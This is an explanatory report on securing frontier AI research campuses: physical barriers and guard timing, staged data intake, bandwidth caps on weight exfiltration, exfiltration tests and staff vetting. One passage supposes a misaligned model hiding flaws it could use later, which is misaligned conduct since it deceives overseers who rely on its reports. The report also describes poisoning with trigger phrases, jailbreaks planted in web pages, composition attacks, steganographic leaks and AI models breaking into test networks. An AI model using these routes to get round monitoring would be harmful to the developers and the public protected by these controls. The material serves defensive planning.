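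For the short term, the foundation recommends starting from the US government's strictest general list of security controls and adding what AI needs. The SL5 draft takes much the same approach. A certificate from an ordinary audit is still useful evidence about passwords, backups and record-keeping, but a buyer who wants protection from a foreign state would also need evidence about walls, signals and guards.

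### Why the alarm has to come early

An intruder with the right tools and enough time can get through any wall. Designers of physical protection therefore compare how long the remaining barriers will hold after an alarm with how long the guards will take to arrive. If the barriers give way first, the guards will arrive too late to keep the intruder out.

Suppose guards arrive 5 minutes after an alarm. An intruder climbs a fence, where a sensor detects 80% of intruders, and takes 2 minutes to reach the building. A second sensor at the outer door detects 90%. He then needs 6 minutes to break through the inner doors to the enclave. Either alarm gives the guards enough time, since the first leaves 8 minutes and the second leaves 6. The chance that both sensors miss him is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, so the guards arrive in time in 98% of attempts.

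| What happens | Alarms that come in time and get a response | Guards arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Fence and door | 98% |
| Guards ignore the fence alarm | Door | 90% |
| Someone leaves an inner door open, so the last stage takes 4 minutes | Fence | 80% |
| Both faults at once | None | 0% |

Ignoring the fence alarm raises the failure rate from 2% to 10%, making a successful break-in five times as likely. The open door raises the risk more, even though both sensors still work. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, which may be wrong if they share a power supply or if an insider can switch both off.

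With a 15-minute response, neither alarm would help. The rules allow 15 minutes only for material that is locked away. A computing hall can't lock its weights away while the accelerators are using them, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply. A thief would also need time to copy the weights and get out, which gives the guards another chance to stop him. But a saboteur needs only to reach the machines, so the barriers should delay him until the guards arrive.

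### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge. They reached the building that stores much of the American supply of highly enriched uranium. They did not get inside, but they had time to paint slogans, splash blood on the wall and strike it with hammers.

The Energy Department's inspector general published its findings that August in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex*. The sensors at the fence had worked, but guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that should have shown them what set off this alarm had been broken for about six months. Managers had relied on patrols to make up for broken equipment instead of repairing it quickly. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and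 assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not immediately secure the intruders.

In the timing example, the guards almost ignored the first sensor, and the patrols meant to replace the camera were too slow. The building's thick walls still held. A better-equipped group would have made more use of the extra minutes.

The inquiry also criticised how the department managed its contractors. One company maintained the cameras and another employed the guards, so the guards could not simply have a broken camera repaired. A campus could easily repeat this mistake if a landlord maintained the building and the AI developer hired the guards. Its managers could watch for early signs of this problem by tracking measures such as the number of false alarms each night and the longest time a broken camera has waited for repair.

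### Inspections and mock attacks

Before a room can become a SCIF, a government official compares the finished building with the approved plans, checks its locks, alarms and shielding, and looks for unapproved changes. This process, called accreditation, would reveal a wall that stops short of the ceiling. It is less likely to reveal that guards have stopped trusting an alarm, because they will probably respond to it properly while the official is watching.

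Each sensor needs many tests to establish its reliability. If a sensor detects all of ten test intruders, its true reliability could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim of 90% reliability, it has to detect 29 out of 29. Some tests should take place in bad weather and in the early hours of the morning, when real intruders are more likely to come.

A mock attack tests the sensors, barriers and guards together. A team plays the intruders, sometimes with inside knowledge, while referees record when the first alarm sounds, when someone acts on it, and how far the attackers have got by then. If the test showed that the guards in the timing example took 7 minutes instead of 5, the alarm at the door would come too late, and the campus would need stronger inner doors or a closer guard post.

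Site staff can cheat on these exercises. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a 2003 exercise. After the 2012 break-in, federal inspectors at the plant found a copy of an upcoming guard test, with the answers, in a patrol car.

Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether a company's accreditation of its own building gives meaningful assurance. A security chief who must open the campus on schedule has a reason to overlook a faulty door. An outside team that chose its own inspection dates and reported to the company's board or a government agency would have less reason to do so.

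## Designing the networks and the movement of data

A campus needs a steady supply of outside data, and its staff need output from the models they train. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes controlling this traffic in stages. Outside data first enters a staging area, where software screens it, and whatever passes moves to the air-gapped research network. Only tested and signed code may move from there into the weight enclave to run, and a deliberately slow connection carries the model's output back.

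### Bringing outside data in

Training data, software libraries and research papers come from people the campus does not control, and any of them could contain an attack. Someone could poison training documents so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. A web page could include a jailbreak, which is text written to make a model ignore its rules. A software library could contain comments meant to fool an AI model that reviews code for flaws.

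Thiergart and colleagues require the staging area to be physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors there examine everything a model might take in, including images, audio, video and configuration files. Anything the detectors flag or cannot process goes into quarantine. Staff then review all the quarantined files or a sample large enough to judge how well the detectors work.

Even accurate detectors would keep many reviewers busy. If 10 million documents arrive each day and the detectors wrongly flag one in a thousand, staff have 10,000 harmless documents to read daily. At two minutes each, that is a full day's work for about 42 people. Setting the detectors to flag fewer documents would reduce the number of reviewers needed but let more attacks through.

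The draft acknowledges the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and it tells companies to invest in better ones. Meanwhile, staff must record which version of a detector screened which data, so they can scan old files again when the detectors improve. A poisoned document that gets through sets off no alarm, but managers can estimate how many get through by planting known attacks in the incoming data and counting how many the detectors miss. This test reveals little about attack methods nobody has thought of yet.

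Screened files then have to cross the air gap. A strict air gap allows no network connection, so staff must carry the files across on drives, which can also carry an attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, probably arrived on a USB stick at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection, and it damaged centrifuges there.

A data diode would make the drives unnecessary and ensure that nothing came back along the same cable. The receiving computer could not request a damaged piece of a file again, so the sender would have to include extra data for repairing errors. A diode is still a live connection into the protected network, so an attacker could use it to send in something harmful, but would get no reply showing whether it had worked.

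### Why experiments run outside the enclave

A program that can use the weights can usually copy them. Engineers therefore test each program before it enters the enclave and then sign it, using a secret key to calculate a signature from the file. The enclave's machines check the signature and run the program only if the file is unchanged since it was signed.

Research code is badly suited to this treatment because researchers may change it dozens of times a day and most versions fail. The draft therefore places their experiments on the wider research network, in confined machines with limited privileges. Lower-risk models can also run there.

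Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write many of the experiments. The protected model stays in the enclave and sends out code, which runs on the research network without full human review. The campus's least trusted code therefore runs on the network with looser rules, and a flaw in the code's confinement could expose other researchers' work, though not the weights directly.

The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave. In an interactive session, a researcher runs a line of code, looks at the result and types the next line, so nobody can review each line before it runs. A few lines would be enough to read part of the weights and print them as if they were a test result.

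The ban will be hardest on researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they often explore the model one small step at a time. They would have to write a complete program outside, try it on a smaller model, submit it for signing and wait. If each review took four hours, someone who used to try 30 ideas a day would manage about two. Reviewers would feel pressure to hurry. A sharp fall in the average review time, or a rise in emergency approvals, would suggest that they were signing programs without properly checking them.

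Reviewing programs one at a time can also miss leaks that occur only when programs are combined. One approved program might save part of the weights in a temporary file, and another might send temporary files out as error logs. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. A possible defence is to have the accelerators accept operations only in an approved order, but current chips cannot enforce this.

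### How quickly the weights could leave

If every other defence fails, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave still slows a thief down. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this limit, because an intruder who controls a computer can change one set in software. For example, outgoing data could pass through a cable whose electronics can only send slowly. The draft does not set a figure, so a company would have to choose one based on the size of its model and how long a theft might go unnoticed.

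Copying the illustrative model out would take 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second and about 185 days over one of 1 megabit per second.

The slower connection can still carry a lot of text. AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is about 4 bytes. At one megabit per second, the connection therefore carries about 31,000 tokens a second. If each person reads five tokens a second, all 1,500 staff could read the model's answers at once and use only about a quarter of its capacity.

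| Limit per second | Tokens per second | Time to send the weights | Time if the thief shrinks the file to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 312 million | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits | 3.1 million | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit | 31,000 | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 kilobits | 310 | 51 years | 13 years |

The last column covers a thief who rounds each weight from two bytes to half a byte before sending it, often with little loss in the model's quality. To hold off such a thief for six months, a campus should set its limit at about 250 kilobits per second, which would be just enough for all the staff to read at once.

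This defence depends on the weights being much larger than the output the project needs. That could be untrue on a campus where AI models, rather than people, read most of the output. If a tenth of the accelerators each produced 1,000 tokens a second, together they would produce 50 million tokens a second, which is 1,600 times what a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry. A connection fast enough for that output could also carry the whole weight file out in under three hours. The defence is also weak for small models. A model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes, which could be sent out in less than two days at 1 megabit per second.

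Where the assumption does not hold, Thiergart and colleagues say the company needs other controls. They also suggest ways to reduce the output. The company could move the systems that need the most data into the enclave, or combine results into a summary before sending them out. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out. Or the company could delete the model's written reasoning and send only its final answer. Safety staff read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, though, so their monitoring tools would then have to run inside the enclave.

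The limit does much less to stop someone from imitating the model. In 185 days, a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry 500 billion tokens of output, plenty to train another model on. But this output goes only to the research network, so a thief would also need a way to get it across the air gap.

### Links between sites

If the campus has a second site or a remote office, some of its data has to cross land that other people control. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices on each link, which encrypt the data twice, so an attacker has to break both layers to read it. If each product had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker knew about, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. However, two manufacturers that use the same chip or software library could share a flaw, so a buyer has to check the components inside both products.

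The devices must use encryption hardware that meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard whose requirements include protection against physical tampering. The National Security Agency certifies devices to a higher standard, but a company would need the government's cooperation to get them.

The draft also calls for a protected distribution system, which is a hardened pipe that encloses the cable and is fitted with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require one only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require it for all weight enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between two buildings. The pipe makes it harder for an attacker to record encrypted traffic now in the hope of decrypting it later.

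On a campus, such a pipe might be a few hundred metres long, and guards could inspect all of it. A pipe from a data centre to an office in another state would be impractical. The draft's overview recommends these pipes for "nearby connections", but its detailed rule has no exception for distance. Read strictly, the rule would prevent researchers in a San Francisco office from querying a model in a distant enclave. A company would need to settle whether the rule applies to such an office before renting it.

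Larger transfers from an enclave have to travel on encrypted drives. One 2-terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection, or 185 times as much as the 1-megabit-per-second outlet. This makes the drives an attractive target. Two people should handle each one, the decryption key should travel separately, and someone should investigate any drive that arrives late or with a broken seal.

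Exchanging drives is still far too slow for spreading an ordinary training run over several sites. If the accelerators pooled a 2-terabyte set of adjustments every 20 seconds, two sites would need a connection of about 800 gigabits per second. If the sites exchanged drives once a day instead, each would make more than 4,000 rounds of adjustments between exchanges, and the two versions of the model would diverge. Daily exchanges might work better for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can run separately.

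Commercial developers are under no such restriction. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in nearly real time. They warn that an attacker could intercept the traffic on such links, or get between two sites and impersonate each to the other. A project that followed the SL5 draft would avoid this risk, but the electricity available at one facility would limit its largest training run.

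### A stricter design for finished models

A data centre that only runs finished models can operate under much tighter restrictions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for one at SL5. The design divides the system into isolated parts and uses data diodes to make the links between them one-way. For instance, a request could enter through one diode and the answer leave through another. The software is fixed, the building has few connections to the outside, and few people may enter.

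The design also relies on formal methods, in which engineers write an exact specification of what a component should do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of inputs, and an attacker looks for one that the testers missed. RAND applies formal methods to the rules for passing data between the isolated parts.

Proving that a component meets its specification is much easier when the component is small and simple, so it helps that the design includes only the features the data centre needs. However, the proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification omits the electromagnetic signals a component gives off, the component could meet it and still leak secrets through those signals.

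Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, describe in their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* how they arrived at similar choices. They started from the losses the data centre must avoid, rather than from a list of possible attacks like the 38 in RAND's 2024 report. They listed the steps the data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and worked out rules for controlling the rest. The resulting design has no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and works intermittently, so its users must tolerate delays.

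Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". The SL5 draft is closer to that approach, because it adapts existing government controls to a network on which researchers can still experiment.

Research needs that flexibility. Researchers change their software constantly, and each change to a proven component would need a new proof. A finished model repeats the same kind of calculation with new inputs, so its software can stay fixed for months. Training also requires more maintenance than running a finished model. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run lasting several weeks. A data centre that only runs finished models can often leave a broken machine switched off until the next planned visit.

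RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Builders could use proven technologies, but the complete system is still only a design, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The weights would also have to come from a training site with looser rules, where they might be easier to steal. A developer could use an SL5 network for research and a data centre like RAND's for a government customer's copy of the model.

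### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft in July 2026. It covers AI data centres in general, including those shared by many customers, and divides their computers into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The access zone has a gateway that receives requests and can limit how many each user sends. Operators can log the requests and answers there and search them for signs of distillation.

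An SL5 network has no public access zone because outsiders cannot connect to it. The campus's owner would still need such a zone for any less capable model it offered to customers from an ordinary data centre. For some high-security data centres, Guo and Tomlinson suggest limiting the rate of traffic in both directions, but give no figure.

Their warning about management controllers matters more for the campus. These small processors on a server's main board run independently of its operating system and connect to the management network, which IAPS also identified as a way to send weights out. If that network left the weight enclave by a separate cable, a thief could use it to bypass the 1-megabit limit. Builders should therefore end the management network inside the enclave, even though administrators would then have to go there to use it.

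Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the site, the buildings, the supply chain and the staff to related work. The public comment period ended on September 25, 2026. Companies may ignore the guidance, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. A campus that wants government customers might eventually have to show that it meets both NIST's guidelines and the SL5 standard.

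### What the defences now face

AI models have become much better at breaking into networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 1, 2026) reports tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had passed a security design review, and the institute had planted no way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a smaller, weakly defended network.

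According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the attacker because the models ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The results therefore don't show what a customer could do with the public version, or whether an alert security team would have stopped the attack.

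These results also do not show that a model could cross an air gap. They are more relevant to what happens once an attacker is inside. A foreign intelligence service could use a model without safeguards, and an AI model doing research on the campus would already have access to the network. If an amateur could get hold of such a model, the $50 attack would be well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

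The tests strengthen the case for physical limits on a campus. An attacker who controls every computer in the enclave can turn off software alarms and change passwords, but he cannot make a slow cable faster or send data through one that isn't installed.

OpenAI strengthened its containment after the incidents in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate measures for research, internal use and public release. During research, models run in sandboxes, confined environments with limited access to other systems. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

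In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit connection could carry 44 gigabytes, or about 2% of the illustrative model's weights. A 1-megabit connection could carry about 4 megabytes. The 35 seconds start when someone orders the halt, so it cannot stop a leak that nobody has noticed.

OpenAI announced changes to its research networks in August. SecurityWeek reported that jobs running model-written or untrusted code must now use stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that an attacker who takes over one job cannot use that job alone to gain unauthorised access to the internet or internal networks. A campus could apply the same principle to its research network, where many AI-written experiments would run side by side.

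### Trying to steal a dummy model

Thiergart and colleagues require exfiltration tests, in which a team tries to get data out of the finished network. The draft lets each company decide how often to run them. In one possible test, engineers would place a 2-terabyte file of random numbers, formatted like real weights, in the enclave. Testers with the access of an ordinary researcher or administrator would then try to move as much of it as possible to an outside computer.

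Testers could first try to get data out through the main outlet, then through the management network, a signed program with a hidden function, or a broken drive leaving the building. Referees would record how much data got out, by which route, and when the security staff noticed.

The bandwidth limit makes the result easier to interpret. At 1 megabit per second, at most 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day. If the testers got 15 gigabytes out in a day, either the limit failed or they found another route. They should also flood the outlet to check that the rate stays at the limit, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the cabling.

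Data hidden inside permitted output is harder to find. A program could encode a secret in its choice between synonyms, a technique called steganography. If the testers could hide data in 1% of the traffic, the weights would take about 51 years to send, but a 32-byte encryption key would take a fraction of a second. Searching the output for hidden messages therefore matters more for protecting keys and algorithmic insights than for protecting weights.

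Between tests, staff can compare the amount of output the enclave's software approved with the amount a separate meter on the cable counted. If the software approved 60 gigabytes in a week and the meter counted 62, someone has to explain the difference. This check would miss a message hidden in approved output, because both counts would include it.

The tests should also assess the people monitoring the network. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes mock attacks on two organisations by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. At both, the testers gained control of the domain, the system that manages user accounts and computers across a network. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

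AI models could make such tests much more frequent. If an attack costs about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, a campus could afford to attack a copy of its network every night. The copy should contain no real weights, in case the attacking model succeeds. A misaligned model might also deliberately not report a flaw that it could use later. Engineers can check for this by planting flaws in the copy and counting how many the model reports, though a model that recognised the planted flaws could report those and still hide the others.

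## Vetting and admitting staff

A secure campus depends on staff to sign code, repair accelerators and carry encrypted drives. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one of them can get past many of the campus's other defences, however strong its walls and networks are.

### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose that a company give every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical security systems. The levels run from SenL-1, for baseline corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the model weights. Managers would review each job's level every year and whenever its duties change.

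Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the US government's questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. It covers past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and criminal offences. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5 it also interviews the candidate and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raises a concern.

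The table divides the illustrative campus's 1,500 staff among the levels. The duties come from the draft, and each level adds to those of the previous one. The staff numbers and most of the jobs are assumptions.

| Level | Staff | Jobs | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | 250 | Canteen, reception, accounts | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-2 | 250 | Office IT, personnel department | None beyond SenL-1 |
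| SenL-3 | 400 | Guards, building engineers, research support | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | 540 | Researchers and engineers | Give notice of travel and acknowledge the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | 60 | Custodians of weights and keys | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

Most reported contacts will be harmless. But if an old classmate offers three researchers the same well-paid consulting job, security staff can spot the pattern only if all three report the offer.

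### The bottleneck at the top

Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort. A SenL-5 holder must escort everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, and the company logs everything these visitors do. Two authorised people must be in the zone at all times. The 540 SenL-4 researchers work in Red Zones, so they would need an escort whenever they are at their desks.

If one holder can watch ten people, the campus needs 54 holders as escorts during working hours. With one in seven on leave or ill, only 51 of its 60 holders are at work. That is too few for escorting alone, and it leaves nobody to approve operations on the weights, since each operation needs at least one SenL-5 custodian. Keeping two holders in a computing hall day and night would take about ten more people.

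If the company raised all 540 researchers to SenL-5, it would have to rescreen about 550 people a year at the strictest level instead of 55. A larger group at that level is also more likely to include a spy. If each person has a 1% chance of being secretly disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 45% among 60 people and 99.8% among 600.

A more workable rule would let SenL-4 staff work unescorted in research offices and keep the strict rule for the weight enclave. This would depart from the draft and give less protection to algorithmic insights, which researchers discuss in those offices. But the strict rule wouldn't protect those insights very well either if it left an exhausted custodian watching ten screens.

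### How the two-person rule works

For operations on the weights, software can enforce the two-person rule by making sure that nobody holds a complete key. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, treats the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian receives a different point on the line. Any two custodians can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone could lie on a line of any slope, so it reveals nothing. (The real version uses whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.)

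The two-person rule fails if both people are disloyal. If each custodian has the same 1% risk of being disloyal, this will happen in one random pair in 10,000. However, the group of 60 has a 12% chance of including at least two disloyal people, and they will try to work together. Two of the three engineers charged in February 2026 with stealing chip secrets were a couple.

Managers can make collusion harder by drawing the pairs at random. If exactly two of the 60 are disloyal, a random draw pairs them once in 1,770 times on average. At ten operations a day, that would still happen about every six months, so the rule needs to be backed up by the physical limit on outgoing data.

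A more common problem is that the second person approves every request without reading it. Security staff can test for this by submitting requests that a careful custodian should refuse.

### What a government investigator can see

A government clearance involves similar steps: a questionnaire, a background investigation with interviews, and a decision (RAND, 2026). The main difference is that federal investigators can search FBI and intelligence files that a private employer can't see. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving job applicants lie detector tests, which some intelligence agencies require.

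State law also limits vetting. In California, where most leading AI companies are headquartered, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments. But access to the report also lets candidates correct mistakes in it.

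According to RAND, a company's staff can get security clearances only if a government agency sponsors them and their official duties require classified information. Needing access to valuable model weights would not qualify them if no government has classified the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private substitute for clearances, but leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. *Personnel Screening*, a working version of the screening rule from their group, the SL5 Task Force, lets companies use either a formal partnership with the government or the private levels. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, with help on vetting as one option. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence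 to itself and send the company only a recommendation. The company would then reject people for reasons it could not examine.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired former US intelligence staff to counter foreign spies. Such staff know how spies recruit people, but once they leave government, they lose access to its files.

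### How long a clearance takes

Federal investigations for the highest-risk jobs, including those that need Top Secret clearance, took an average of 82 days from April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Excluding the slowest tenth of cases, the average was 67 days, down from 157 in the summer of 2025. The whole process, from sending out the forms to recording the decision, took 148 days in early 2026, against a target of 75.

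If 15% of the campus's 600 researchers and custodians left each year, it would need 90 replacements a year. If each vetting decision took 148 days, about 36 people would be waiting for one at any time.

About 80% of government recruits start work before their investigation ends, on a preliminary decision based on partial checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting early is a reasonable risk for many office jobs, but a new custodian could do serious damage before the investigation ended. Thiergart and colleagues require extra controls for anyone who starts early.

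Delays could grow again. According to the council's supplement, pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter, though its main report shows a smaller rise, to 121,000. The clearance agency is using AI to speed up its work, but the wider modernisation of vetting has had repeated delays and cost overruns (Defense One, 2026).

The official figures have been unreliable before. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, found that 63% of the 305 statistics it checked from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. Much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 made the clearance process look faster than it was. Agencies say they have since corrected their method, so the 2026 figures may be more accurate.

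### What a citizenship rule would cost

The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. In July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. Just Security also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

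Neither figure measures how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because some foreign-born researchers have become citizens and some foreign-educated ones were born in America. AI companies don't publish their numbers. If the 70% applied to the illustrative campus, 420 of its 600 researchers and custodians would be in this group. If half of them were citizens, the rule would exclude the other 210, more than a third of the research staff. Some of those excluded would probably go to competitors, including ones in China, which recruits foreign researchers through state programmes.

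On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone outside the company and for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. A campus that lost a third of its researchers this suddenly might lose the only people who understood parts of its code.

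Advocacy groups argue that weak federal oversight of companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia leaves trade secrets exposed, Casiano (2026) reports in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*. The October arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder strengthened their case. He is a Saudi national who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. By mid-October prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

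A citizenship rule would have excluded the OpenAI engineer and Linwei Ding, the Chinese national who took Google's files, but not Theodore Hall, the American who spied at Los Alamos. Export rules such as the June order generally treat green card holders like citizens, so they would not have excluded the OpenAI engineer.

Just Security recommends vetting staff by their foreign ties instead of their citizenship. American arms export rules already let some companies do this by checking for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business interests there. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest checks.

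Chinese nationals would still face extra barriers. Each would need a separate export licence for controlled work and couldn't do that work until the licence was granted. The government's policy is to refuse these licences under the arms rules, so a company might keep Chinese nationals out of tests that involve asking a model about weapons. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens. Checking ties would exclude fewer people than a citizenship rule, but it would be hardest on researchers who visit their parents in China, and most of those researchers are not spies.

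### The effect on research

Of the restrictions on staff, the phone ban is the easiest to measure in lost working time. If 600 people each leave the Red Zone twice a day to check their messages, and each trip takes ten minutes, the campus loses 200 working hours a day, equal to the work of 25 full-time staff. A phone room beside the exit would shorten the trips.

The effect of limiting conversation between staff is harder to measure. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. He found that secrecy reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. The secrecy orders hid inventions from outsiders, whereas compartments also hide work from colleagues, so the effect on a campus could be larger. However, campus staff could still read papers from outside, which might reduce the effect.

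The evidence for AI companies themselves is expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to interfere noticeably with productivity at ISL3, and to reshape how an organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5. They also expect protecting insights to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because it restricts more of people's daily work. ISL4 includes reviews of publications and rules on social media, which would deter researchers who want to build a public reputation.

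Evidence about recruitment and resignation is mostly testimony. The Performance Accountability Council reports that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process, but gives no number. Dean Ball's prediction that engineers would sooner join a startup than move to North Dakota is untested. A company could learn more by asking its researchers, before choosing a site, whether they would move and what would change their minds. It could also run one team under the full rules for six months and compare its output and resignations with those of a similar team.

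Some people might prefer a secure campus because it could offer more computing power than any rival, and colleagues who also believe the work needs protection. High pay could make up for some of the restrictions, though it would do little for a researcher whose partner can't find work nearby.

### Resentment and changes of mind

Close monitoring may make people less loyal. In an experiment by the management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues, people told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than people who were not. The researchers attributed this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. According to the American security guidance behind the SL5 draft, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes, so a company whose monitoring makes staff resentful may increase the risk of such crimes.

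Thiel's group also found that fair treatment weakened the effect. A campus could tell staff what it records, let them challenge a suspicion, and focus its monitoring on actions that matter, such as copying model weights, rather than on keystrokes. The experiment involved ordinary workers and small temptations, so it is only weak evidence about spies.

False alarms will cause much of the resentment. Suppose three of the 1,500 staff are spies, and a monitoring system flags 90% of spies and 5% of everyone else. It will flag two or three spies and about 75 innocent people. Managers will lose good staff if they treat every alert as an accusation, but they will miss spies if they get so used to false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously.

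Vetting can also miss people whose intentions change after they join. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began uploading files. If staff are screened every 13 months, someone who turns against the company at a random moment has an average of six and a half months before the next screening, which is enough time to steal files.

The US government uses continuous vetting, in which automated searches look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs. At the end of June 2026, its main clearance agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. But automated searches can't detect a new political belief. Each serious alert also needs a human investigator, and the backlog of such cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the council's supplement.

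Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include compulsory holidays and job rotation at ISL4. A custodian hiding extra copies of a file may have to be at work every day to keep them hidden, and a replacement may find them. These measures can reveal misconduct without anyone having to guess an employee's beliefs.

### Whether AI reduces the number of people

If AI models did most of the research, the campus might need far fewer people with access. For example, if 100 supervisors replaced the 540 researchers, with one escort for every ten people, they would need only ten escorts. The 60 custodians could easily provide them.

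Repairs would still need people. If 5% of the campus's 500,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 68 every day. If each replacement took an hour with two people present, 17 people would spend a full working day inside the most sensitive part of the site. Robots might eventually do this work, but they would need people to maintain them.

Each remaining supervisor would also have more power. A researcher who directs a thousand AI agents can learn about more projects than one who writes code alone, and can hide a harmful instruction among many ordinary ones.

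The models would be insiders too. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that organisations are giving AI tasks that people used to do, but are not applying what they know about managing human insiders. Some of that knowledge carries over easily, since a company can give each model only the access it needs, log its actions and withdraw its permissions when the job ends.

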